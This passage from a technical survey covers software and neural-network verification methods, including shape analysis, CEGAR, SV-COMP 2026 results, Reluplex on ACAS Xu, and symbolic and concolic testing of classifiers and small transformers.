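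A bounded proof, like a Korat run without failures, does not cover structures larger than the bound. TACO's proofs also do not cover runs in which a loop needs more than ten passes. Raising these limits is practical only up to a point, since TACO already needed five hours for search in a red-black tree with up to 17 nodes.

### Shape analysis: proofs for every size

A proof for lists of every length cannot deal with each node individually, so shape analysis groups the nodes by their properties and records only which groups can occur. Wies, Kuncak and colleagues present one such tool, Bohne, in *On Verifying Complex Properties using Symbolic Shape Analysis* (2006).

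In one of their examples, a program inserts a new node n into a sorted list. A loop moves a pointer, curr, along the list until it reaches the right place. Three yes/no properties of a node are useful here: whether it is in the list, whether the program can reach it by following next pointers from curr, and whether its value is smaller than n's. These properties divide the nodes into at most eight groups, however long the list is. One group stays empty throughout the loop, because every list node behind curr has a value smaller than n's. This is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass, and it explains why the loop stops at the right place.

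Bohne finds such invariants itself. It starts with the groups that are possible before the loop, adds the groups that one pass through the loop can produce from them, and repeats until a pass produces nothing new. The process always ends because a fixed list of properties allows only finitely many descriptions. Bohne then checks whether the invariant implies the specification.

For the sorted list, that last step needed two solvers. MONA, which handles reachability, can show that the new list contains exactly the old nodes and n, but it cannot compare numbers. CVC Lite can, but it needs MONA's result to show that the list is still sorted. Bohne passes that result from MONA to CVC Lite as part of the invariants it derives.

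| Operation | Properties used | Supplied by the user | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singly linked list, reversal | 7 | 2 | 4 s |
| Doubly linked list, adding at the end | 7 | 1 | 3 s |
| Sorted list, insertion | 11 | 3 | 18 s |
| Two-level skip list, insertion | 16 | 3 | 35 s |
| Tree, insertion | 11 | 3 | 81 s |
| Tree with parent pointers, insertion | 11 | 3 | 83 s |
| Array, preserving an invariant | 7 | 5 | 57 s |

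These times are for a laptop processor from the mid-2000s. The results hold for every size. As with TACO, the user writes the data structure's invariant and the specification. The user also chooses the properties in the third column, which takes some insight into why the code works. If an important property is missing, the analysis groups together nodes that behave differently, and the proof may fail even though the program is correct.

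None of these benchmarks is a balanced tree. A red-black tree must have the same number of black nodes on every path from the root to a leaf, which is harder to express as a property of single nodes than "smaller than n". Galeotti and colleagues tried Jahob, the larger verification system that includes Bohne, on their own examples, and one of Bohne's developers helped them write the models. Jahob did not prove the specifications, and its counterexamples were raw solver formulas that they could not interpret. They used Jahob's proof language, so this was not a direct test of Bohne, but it suggests that such proofs could require considerable expertise.

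### Abstraction for recognising repeated states

In *Symbolic Execution with Abstraction*, Anand, Păsăreanu and Visser use similar groups of nodes for a different purpose. Symbolic execution of a loop over a list of unknown length never ends, because every pass can add another node. Their tool stops a path when it reaches a state that an earlier state already covers, and it uses abstraction only to compare states.

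In their example, a method looks for the first node whose value is greater than v. After two loop iterations, the symbolic list consists of the first node, one node that the loop has passed, and the current node. After three iterations, the list has two passed nodes in the middle, so the states differ. The abstraction merges neighbouring nodes that no program variable points to into a summary node, whose value may be that of any node it replaces. With the two middle nodes merged, the later state has the same shape as the earlier one, and its constraints on the values are no weaker. The tool therefore abandons the path, and the analysis ends after finitely many steps.

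Execution always continues from the exact symbolic state, so every error the tool reports is real and comes with an input that triggers it. However, the tool may abandon a path because its summary matches an earlier one, even though the exact state is new, and so miss an error further along that path. A run without errors therefore does not, in general, prove that the program is free of errors, even for small lists. In the example above, the merging loses no information, but Anand and colleagues established this by examining the states themselves.

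Anand and colleagues tried the method on two short programs with planted bugs. One program splits a linked list by value, and the tool found its bug with a list of two elements. The other is the partition step of the Quicksort algorithm, where the tool found an access beyond the end of an array with four elements. On the corrected versions, the search ended after storing 12 and 13 states. Without abstraction, it would not have ended. They call these experiments preliminary. The guarantee of finitely many states covers only the shape of the list, and the numbers stored in it can still produce an endless series of different constraints.

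### Refining an abstraction after a false alarm

Bohne's users choose the properties in advance. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, usually shortened to CEGAR, starts with a coarse abstraction and adds properties only when a false alarm shows that they are needed. Kroening, Groce and Clarke, in *Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement Via Program Execution*, describe the standard loop for software in four steps:

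1. Build an abstract program in which a few true/false statements, such as "i < 100", replace the original variables. It must allow everything the real program can do.
2. Search the abstract program for a violation. If there is none, the real program is correct too.
3. If there is one, check whether the real program can follow the same steps. If it can, the error is real.
4. Otherwise, add statements that exclude this false alarm and return to step 1.

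The loop may never end, since the underlying problem is undecidable. Its best-known successes were with device drivers, where the properties depended on control flow and simple relations between integers. Kroening and colleagues report that the tools of the time often failed on complex data structures. The theorem provers in steps 3 and 4 used logics poorly suited to such structures. Programs with dynamic data structures can also produce violations a thousand or more steps long, and step 3 has to analyze the whole sequence at once.

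Their test program shows how buffer length alone can defeat the method. It reads characters into a fixed-size buffer and keeps a counter i, but never checks whether the buffer is full. The first abstraction leaves out i, so it allows an overflow at the first character. The tool adds a statement about i to exclude this false alarm, but the next one comes one character later, and so on until the buffer is really full. A conventional CEGAR tool needed 41 seconds for a buffer of ten characters and 700 seconds for 50, and it reached its time limit at 100. When the missing check was added to the program, the same tool found a proof in 0.01 seconds.

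Kroening and colleagues' tool, CRunner, runs the real program and uses the abstraction only to choose the next input. It needs to examine only a few steps ahead of each input, and it found the overflow in 1.5 seconds for every buffer size up to 100,000. It also found a known overflow in the email filter SpamAssassin in three seconds. The researchers saw no advantage for correct programs, because a proof still requires an abstraction without false alarms. CRunner does not support recursion, which many tree algorithms use.

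### Heap programs in SV-COMP 2026

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the rules of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. Each tool has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. It earns two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation, and loses 32 for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm.

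Three groups of C programs mainly concern heap data. In one, the tool must show that the program never reaches a given error function. The other two require memory safety, which means that every pointer access and every release of memory is valid and that the program does not lose track of memory it has allocated. These requirements are weaker than the full specifications in TACO's experiments. The table gives selected scores from SV-COMP (2026).

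| Tool | Main method | Heap, error function (max. 407) | Heap, memory safety (max. 515) | Linked lists, memory safety (max. 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC-kind | bounded model checking with k-induction | 353 | 355 | 128 |
| Symbiotic | program slicing and symbolic execution | 310 | 337 | 130 |
| CPAchecker | several analyses, many based on abstraction | 282 | 319 | 201 |
| PredatorHP | shape analysis | 314 | 302 | 220 |
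| CBMC | bounded model checking | 291 | 206 | 127 |
| UAutomizer | abstraction refinement | 248 | 218 | 22 |

K-induction extends bounded model checking to runs of any length. Besides checking the first k steps, the tool tries to prove that if the property holds for any k consecutive steps, it also holds at the next step. With k-induction, ESBMC-kind had the highest scores in both general heap groups. Program slicing removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the property, so symbolic execution has less to explore.

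The shape analyser PredatorHP scored highest on linked lists, with 220 points to ESBMC-kind's 128. Of the 134 programs in that group, 106 are correct and 28 contain an error, so PredatorHP's score requires at least 96 correct proofs. ESBMC-kind produced at most 64, assuming it made no mistakes. PredatorHP had no team maintaining it, and the organisers ran it as an inactive entry, outside the official ranking, as they did CBMC.

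UAutomizer won the competition overall and came third in memory safety, behind Symbiotic and CPAchecker. Its 22 points on linked lists suggest that the difficulty Kroening and colleagues described in 2004 persists, at least for some tools that depend on refinement.

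## Aircraft collision avoidance: case splitting with a constraint solver

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It reads the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified flight hardware. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that fit into 3 MB. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified a prototype of these networks, and researchers have used the networks as a benchmark since.

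Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ at which the intruder appears, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the two speeds v_own and v_int. The system also uses its previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically. The developers trained a separate network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of this time, 45 in all. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas the image classifiers described earlier chose the class with the highest.

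### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The first concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. The score for "clear of conflict" should then stay below a fixed limit:

ρ ≥ a, v_own ≥ b and v_int ≤ c imply y_clear ≤ d,

where a, b, c and d are constants. The solver receives the three conditions on the left together with the violation, y_clear > d.

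Other properties compare the scores with each other. Under properties 3 and 4, the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. A violation is an input for which y_clear is no higher than any of the other four scores. Under property 8, if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network must advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. The solver can check this with three queries, one for each forbidden advisory.

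These properties cover whole regions of airspace, so they are global in the sense used earlier. Reluplex can express any property made up of linear inequalities, including robustness properties, some of which it also proved. An inequality can relate one input to another, for example by requiring the intruder to be slower than the aircraft running the system by at least a certain amount. Reluplex cannot express a condition on how fast the two aircraft are approaching each other, because that involves the cosines of angles.

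Property 2 shows that choosing good properties is hard. It requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it tested. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

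### Why the problem is hard

The proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT as a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies every clause. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time.

The SAT ReLU benchmark at VNN-COMP consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. The following weights are one choice that fits these dimensions. Take the formula

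(p or q or not r) and (not p or not q or r),

with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets one ReLU, which outputs 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 if at least one is true:

h1 = ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) = ReLU(r − p − q)
h2 = ReLU(1 − (1 − p) − (1 − q) − r) = ReLU(p + q − r − 1)

The first output, y1 = 1 − h1 − h2, equals 1 only if no clause fails. For p = 1, q = 0 and r = 0, both ReLUs output 0 and y1 is 1, so these values satisfy the formula. For p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, the first clause fails and y1 is 0.

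One output is not enough, because the inputs can also be fractions. If every variable is ½, the parts of each clause add up to 1½, every clause ReLU outputs 0, and y1 is 1, whatever the formula. The second output excludes such inputs. Each variable x gets two more ReLUs, which contribute

ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − ½)

to y2. This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so y2 is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. With three variables and two clauses, the hidden layer has 2 + 6 = 8 ReLUs.

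The property to verify is that y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 never hold together. A counterexample gives a solution to the 3-SAT puzzle, and a proof of the property shows that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, so the problem is NP-hard. It is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete, because given the phase of every ReLU at a counterexample, a single linear program can confirm that the property fails.

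This describes the worst case, and a collision avoidance network does not encode a logic puzzle. The tools' relative performance does differ between the two benchmarks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, nnenum, a tool based on abstraction, solved every ACAS Xu instance in 2025 but only 44 of the 100 SAT ReLU instances.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The obvious way to use a solver is to write each ReLU as an "or" between its two phases. With 300 ReLUs, there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of phases. Katz and colleagues tried this on eight simple queries, all of which had solutions, with a limit of four hours each. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems, solved three within about a second but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, seven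 in under ten seconds and the other in 93.

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, b for the weighted sum before the ReLU and f for the output after it. At first it treats them as if they had nothing to do with each other. It then works as follows:

1. Use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints. If there are none, this case contains no counterexample.
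2. Look for a ReLU with f ≠ max(0, b). If there is none, the values describe a counterexample.
3. Repair the ReLU by changing b or f, and return to step 1, because the change may have broken a linear constraint.
4. If the same ReLU has already needed five repairs, split on it. One case requires b ≥ 0 and f = b, the other b ≤ 0 and f = 0.

The property holds if every case ends without a counterexample.

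Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two ReLUs. The ReLUs take the weighted sums b1 = x and b2 = −x and return f1 and f2, and the network's output is y = f1 + f2. The query is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with all variables at 0.

| Change | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
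| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| raise y, then f1 to match | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f1 is not ReLU(b1) |
| repair the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b1 is not x |
| adjust x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b2 is not −x |
| adjust b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Reluplex has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting at all. The naive method might have examined up to four combinations of phases.

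Reluplex leaves a ReLU's phase open until repeated repairs fail, much as lazy initialisation for trees leaves a pointer open until the program reads it. Like BLISS, it also tightens bounds during the search. If the constraints imply that b is always positive, the ReLU must be active, so Reluplex fixes its phase without a split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

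### Learning from a failed combination

Splitting can still waste a lot of work by reaching the same contradiction repeatedly. Suppose the weighted sum of neuron A is x − 0.6 and that of neuron B is 0.4 − x. A can be active only if x is at least 0.6, and B only if x is at most 0.4, so they are never active together. A search that makes A active and splits on 20 other neurons before trying to make B active could reach this contradiction in 2²⁰ branches, about a million.

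SMT solvers avoid this by learning from conflicts. One component, a SAT solver, keeps a true/false variable for each ReLU, with true meaning active. A second component, the theory solver, checks whether the phases chosen so far are compatible with the network's weights and the property. When they are not, the solver traces which choices caused the contradiction and adds a clause to its formula, here "A is inactive or B is inactive". From then on, it sets B to inactive as soon as it sets A to active. This clause rules out a quarter of all phase combinations, because it applies regardless of the phases of the other 298 ReLUs.

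The solver can also undo more than one split at a time. In an example from Katz and colleagues, it has made eight nested splits when it finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. It can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 at once, because no choice at those splits would have removed the contradiction.

Marabou, released in 2019 as the successor to Reluplex, extended the method to other functions made up of linear pieces, such as the maximum of several neurons. Marabou 2.0 (2024) also accepts some smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, and can produce proofs that a separate program checks. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) lists Marabou among the many tools that now use bound propagation, either alone or within a search over cases.

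NeuralSAT, developed at George Mason University, is the clearest current example of conflict learning for networks. Its SAT solver chooses phases and learns clauses in the way just described. Its theory solver uses abstraction to compute limits on the network's outputs for the phases chosen so far. If no output within those limits violates the property, that combination of phases cannot produce a violation, and the SAT solver can learn from it. According to LeCates and Wu, the limits come from the same software library used by α,β-CROWN, a tool built on bound propagation. The two families of methods have largely merged in NeuralSAT, so its results do not measure conflict learning on its own.

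Shorter learned clauses are more useful because they exclude more of the search. If the solver cannot narrow down the cause of a contradiction, the clause lists every phase chosen so far and excludes little more than the branch that has just failed. Short explanations are probably rarer in a fully connected network, where each neuron depends on all the neurons in the layer before it, than in a binary tree, where two pointers are enough to reveal a loop.

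### Splitting on inputs

A verifier can also split cases by halving the range of an input, as in the two-neuron network, instead of splitting on ReLU phases. Most ReLUs stay in one phase over a small enough part of the input space, so a few halvings can fix the phases of many ReLUs at once. The method also works for functions that have no phases, such as the sigmoid.

Splitting the input ranges is practical with five inputs. Halving each range once gives 32 boxes, and halving each range four times gives about a million. A verifier would rarely need all of them, since it divides a box further only if the proof for that box fails. For a digit image with 784 pixels, halving each range once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. For this reason, PyRAT splits on inputs for smaller networks and problems, and on ReLUs for larger ReLU networks.

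Having few inputs also helps a verifier that splits on phases. Each of the 50 ReLUs in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network switches phase along a flat boundary through the five-dimensional input space. These boundaries divide the space into at most 2,369,936 regions, each with one combination of phases. Fifty ReLUs have 2⁵⁰ conceivable combinations, about 10¹⁵, so at most one in 475 million corresponds to a region. The later layers add more boundaries, but the same kind of limit applies to them.

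Geometry rules out most combinations of active and inactive neurons in the first layer, much as the invariant ruled out most combinations of pointers in trees. The geometric effect disappears as the number of inputs grows. With 50 or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ combinations may be possible.

### From days to seconds

In 2017, Reluplex took about five minutes per network to verify property 4 and about eleven minutes for property 3. Property 1 took an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes and about 37,000 splits per network for the 41 networks Reluplex could verify. It did not finish on the other four.

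VNN-COMP 2025 used the same networks and properties. The organisers tested the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network. This gave 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. PyRAT solved 185, and CORA, another abstraction-based tool, solved 183. NNV, the tool that begins with simulations, solved 110.

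The next table compares times for the six properties that apply to a single network. Kaulen and colleagues number the instances without naming the properties, so the table assumes that they kept the original order. The results agree with those from 2017 wherever Reluplex finished.

| Property | Result | Reluplex, 2017 | NeuralSAT, 2025 | nnenum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | holds | 5 h 23 min | 20 s | 1.9 s |
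| 6 | holds | 50 h 5 min | 20 s | 4.7 s |
| 7 | violated | did not finish | 95 s | 33 s |
| 8 | violated | 11 h 8 min | 88 s | 1.2 s |
| 9 | holds | 27 h 41 min | 20 s | 2.9 s |
| 10 | holds | 5 h 32 min | 20 s | 1.5 s |

Start-up accounts for about six seconds of each NeuralSAT time and one second of each nnenum time. Part of the improvement comes from hardware. NeuralSAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, while nnenum had 64 virtual processors but no graphics processor. The instances have also been public for years, so developers have had time to improve their tools on them. But faster machines alone are unlikely to explain a reduction from 50 hours to five seconds.

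Property 7 requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex could neither prove nor refute it, which Katz and colleagues attributed to the large input region and the particular network. Current tools find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN took 6.4 seconds to find one, nearly all of which was start-up time.

Finding the 13-node bug in the binomial heap was much faster than proving that smaller heaps were correct. NeuralSAT's times on ACAS Xu don't always follow this pattern. For most of the violated instances, it took barely longer than its start-up time. At least five others took more than a minute, including one that took 114 seconds, close to the time limit. For comparison, it proved property 1 in about 20 seconds on a typical network.

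### More neurons, more cases

The developers of Relusplitter, a VNN-COMP benchmark, take an existing network and rewrite it so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs that can be in either phase. For example, if the weighted sum z of a ReLU is always positive, the ReLU simply passes z on, and a verifier can ignore it. But z also equals

ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t

for any constant t. If t is in the middle of the range of z, the network now has two ReLUs that both change phase.

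The benchmark mixes original and rewritten instances based on ACAS Xu networks and several image classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 instances, and nnenum solved only 24. Because the benchmark includes image classifiers, nnenum's result is not directly comparable with its perfect score on ACAS Xu. Still, how hard a network is to verify depends on how it is written as well as on the function it computes. Korat had a similar weakness, since its speed depended on the order of the checks in repOk.

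Reluplex handled networks about ten times as large as those earlier exact methods could verify, which had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Its networks had 300 ReLUs, which is still few compared with image classifiers. A verifier that had to split on 10% of a million ReLUs would face up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ cases, so verifying larger networks requires bounds that show whether nearly every ReLU is active or inactive without splitting.

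### Constraint programming and rounding errors

The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but its implementation does not guarantee soundness. SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, which takes at least ten times as long as rounded arithmetic. Reluplex may perform millions of simplex steps on one network, so Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic. Their program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations from the original ones if the error exceeded one millionth. These checks make a wrong result less likely but still possible.

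The SAT ReLU networks are a severe test of how a solver handles rounding errors. With the weights given above, y1 can never exceed 1 and y2 can never fall below 0, so every counterexample meets both conditions with no margin, and a tiny error is enough to make a solver miss it.

Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), ran five tools on nine of these instances, with a limit of five minutes each. They switched off the tools' built-in attacks, which look for counterexamples before verification begins. With its default search, α,β-CROWN classified two networks as safe even though they have counterexamples. On a graphics processor, it was wrong on one of them. PyRAT's graphics-processor version was wrong on the same two. Its ordinary-processor version, which controls rounding, made no mistakes but finished only one instance.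 Marabou found all six counterexamples but proved none of the remaining instances. NeuralSAT solved eight instances and stopped with an error on the ninth.

The competition used different settings, under which α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly. Nine instances are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, but a single false proof shows that a tool is unsound in that configuration.

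Tsao and Talbot's own tool, JET, uses methods from constraint programming, a field that has dealt with rounding errors for decades. JET gives every variable an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. It then narrows the intervals from the inputs to the outputs and from the violated property back to the inputs. If this leaves an empty interval, the current box of input ranges contains no counterexample. Otherwise JET tests the midpoint of the box and, if that is not a counterexample, splits the widest input range in half. It never splits on hidden neurons, because the inputs determine their values.

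Working backwards from the output can reduce the number of splits. In the two-neuron network, where y = h1 − h2 and both neurons compute ReLU(x), a violation requires y > 0.25. Since h2 is at least 0, h1 must be greater than 0.25, and so must x. But then h2 is also greater than 0.25, so h1 and x must be greater than 0.5. After two more rounds, x would have to be greater than 1, which is outside the input range. This proves the property without splitting, whereas forward interval analysis alone needed five pieces.

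JET gave no wrong results in the experiment, but it found counterexamples for only two of the small networks and ran out of time on the other seven. Tsao and Talbot think this is probably because JET breaks every weighted sum into many three-variable constraints, which makes the problem much larger, and because its intervals do not record how neurons depend on one another. The number of inputs is probably another obstacle, since JET splits only on inputs and SAT ReLU networks can have up to 100. JET returns "unknown" if a box is still undecided when it becomes narrower than one millionth, so it is not complete for a fixed precision.

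## Networks translated into programs: symbolic execution

Reluplex and its successors are solvers written for networks. Another approach is to translate the network into an ordinary program and apply existing software analysis techniques. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) does this with DeepCheck, which it describes as a "lightweight" symbolic analysis. Two of DeepCheck's five developers had earlier worked on heap programs, Sarfraz Khurshid on Korat and Corina Păsăreanu on symbolic execution with summary nodes for lists.

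### Each ReLU becomes a branch

The translation needs only a few lines for each neuron:

```
val = bias
for each input j of the neuron:
    val = val + weight[j] * input[j]
if val > 0:
    output = val
else:
    output = 0
```

Each path through the whole program is one combination of ReLU phases, as in Urban's program with four ReLUs. A program with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ possible paths, which is 524,288 for 19 ReLUs and about 275 billion for 38.

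A path fixes every phase, so each test "val > 0" adds one linear inequality to the path condition. In a fully connected network, the inequality usually involves every input, because each first-layer neuron receives all the inputs and later layers combine their outputs.

A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and three ReLUs shows how the inequalities depend on the path:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), g = ReLU(2 · h1 − h2).

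| h1 | h2 | Weighted sum of g | Possible phases of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 − 3 · x2 + 1 | both |
| active | inactive | 2 · x1 − 2 · x2 | active |
| inactive | active | 1 − x1 − x2 | inactive |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | inactive |

In the second row, h1 is active only if x1 > x2, so the weighted sum of g must be positive and the tool can drop the other branch. Five of the eight paths remain. If all three ReLUs are active, the path condition is x1 − x2 > 0, x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 and x1 − 3 · x2 + 1 > 0. This condition contains no "or", so a linear-programming solver can handle it.

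### DeepCheck: one image, one path

Gopinath and colleagues found that building the condition for even one path with standard methods could take considerable time. They also found that a condition with a single unknown could be hard for an SMT solver to solve because the formula was so long. DeepCheck therefore follows only the path that one concrete image takes.

As the image passes through the network, DeepCheck records how each neuron depends on the pixels as a list of coefficients, one per pixel. If the neuron's ReLU is inactive, it sets the whole list to zero. At the end, it has each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixels, without calling a solver.

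DeepCheck uses these coefficients to rank the pixels by importance. The most successful of its three rankings multiplies a pixel's coefficient by its value. The coefficients are the same numbers as the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, so any standard method for computing gradients could supply them. Symbolic execution contributes more in the next step, which looks for a changed image with a different label:

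1. Replace one pixel with an unknown X and leave the others as they are.
2. Require every ReLU to keep its phase. Each of these conditions has the form B + C · X > 0 or B + C · X ≤ 0, so it sets at most an upper or a lower limit on X.
3. Require X to be a permitted pixel value and some other class to have the highest score.
4. Ask the SMT solver Z3 for a value of X that meets all the conditions.

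The test network classified MNIST digits with 92% accuracy. It had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of ten ReLUs each, and ten outputs. Gopinath and colleagues took one training image of each digit and found that every image had at least one pixel that could change the label. The ten images had 126 such pixels out of 7,840. Each image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, so they tried only the 741 pairs among the 39 most important pixels. The table gives the results for five of the ten images.

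| Digit | Pixels that can change the label | Tries to find one, from the top left | Tries, most important first | Successful pairs out of 741 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 489 | 6 | 198 |
| 2 | 1 | 516 | 19 | 48 |
| 3 | 1 | 346 | 21 | 93 |
| 7 | 47 | 156 | 1 | 651 |
| 8 | 2 | 211 | 19 | 111 |

Many successful pairs contain a pixel that would succeed by itself, but 819 of the 2,830 pairs across all ten images do not. A pixel's change can be as large as white to black, so these results are not comparable with robustness within a small ε.

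*Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, the full version of the work by Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, adds a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network has one convolutional layer, reads 30 words and represents each word by 30 numbers. DeepCheck treats all the numbers for the most important words as unknowns, solves for them, and replaces each solution with the nearest real word. This replacement can change the phases, so the tool runs the network again on the new sentence. In one negative review, replacing "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode" turned the result positive. Choosing words by importance required fewer replacements than choosing at random for seven of the eleven sentences, and more for the other four.

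If Z3 finds no solution for a pixel, no value of X that keeps the image on the same path changes the label. Gopinath and colleagues call this a proof that the network is robust to changes in that pixel, but step 2 excludes every image that takes a different path, so a value of X that switches a single ReLU could still change the label.

DeepCheck examines only one path through the network, but when a single pixel varies, every possible path could be examined. As the pixel's value X moves from black to white, each of the ten neurons in the first layer changes phase at most once, which divides the range into at most 11 pieces. The second layer divides each of those pieces into at most 11 in the same way, and the third layer does so again. At most 11³ = 1,331 paths are therefore possible, out of the 2³⁰ (about a billion) that 30 ReLUs allow.

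### NeuroSPF: a Java tool for networks

DeepCheck was a new program, whereas *NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) adapted Symbolic PathFinder, the tool that others had used on red-black trees. NeuroSPF translates a network from Keras, a common machine-learning library, into Java. The user then marks some pixels or some of the network's weights as symbolic. Marking weights could help in repairing a faulty network.

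The first obstacle was reading the weights. Symbolic PathFinder interprets Java programs on its own virtual machine, which makes reading files very slow. NeuroSPF moves this work to the normal Java machine through what Symbolic PathFinder calls peer classes. Usman and colleagues measured how long each version took to classify 100 images, with a limit of one hour:

| Network | Keras | Translated Java | Symbolic PathFinder | NeuroSPF |
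|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, lower accuracy | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | over 1 hour | 34 s |
| MNIST, higher accuracy | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 40 min | 43 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 s | 4.2 s | over 1 hour | 32 min |

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the network for it has 15 layers and 890,000 weights. The times measure how long a network takes to run inside the tool. They give little indication of how long symbolic analysis takes, because that depends on how many inputs are unknown and how many execution paths those inputs create.

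Usman and colleagues give one example of the analysis, in which they made one pixel of an MNIST image symbolic. After 54 seconds, NeuroSPF found that raising the pixel's value from 0 to 218 (out of 255) changed the label from 8 to 9. This is a confirmed counterexample for that image, but it proves nothing about other images. They expect that making all the inputs symbolic "will likely not scale" without heuristics designed for the purpose.

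### Concolic testing: leaving the path on purpose

DeepCheck looks for errors on the path that the original image takes through the program. Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") uses a concrete run to reach other paths. The tool runs the program on an input and records the condition at each branch. It then keeps the conditions before a chosen branch, negates the condition at that branch, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies them all. The new input takes the other side of the branch, and the process repeats.

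The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) credits Youcheng Sun and colleagues with bringing the method to networks in 2018. Their tool, DeepConcolic, generates inputs until they meet a coverage target, such as activating every neuron with at least one input. The network misclassifies some of these inputs.

Coverage of this kind is weak evidence of correctness. Two inputs that put every ReLU in opposite phases would cover both the active and inactive phase of each one, yet exercise only two of the 2ⁿ paths. According to the survey, the method has limited effectiveness because networks have no explicit control flow. The translation adds branches as "if" statements, but unlike the branches of a tree routine, they don't separate cases that a programmer meant to treat differently.

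A more recent tool searches directly for inputs that change the network's label, instead of aiming for coverage. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs, to small transformers, the type of network on which language models are based. Transformers use exponentials, which the solver cannot handle. When PyCT reaches an exponential, it inserts the value computed for the current input and ignores how that value depends on the input. Because this makes the solver's version of the network approximate, PyCT runs every candidate input on the original network before reporting it.

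To choose which branch to reverse first, PyCT estimates how strongly the neurons behind each branch influence the prediction, and gives priority to influential branches that come early in the path. On a two-layer transformer, it succeeded on 60 of 100 images this way, compared with 56 when it took branches in the order they appeared. The median time per image fell from 468 to 230 seconds.

Hong and colleagues ran PyCT for up to 15 minutes on each of 100 CIFAR-10 images per network and let it change a single input number. Their baseline, differential evolution, searches by trial and error using only the network's outputs.

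| Network | Weights | Labels changed by PyCT | Labels changed by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 396,000 | 46 | 4 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 397,000 | 54 | 8 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,000 | 40 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 85 | 21 |
| VGG16 | 15.0 million | 75 | 33 |

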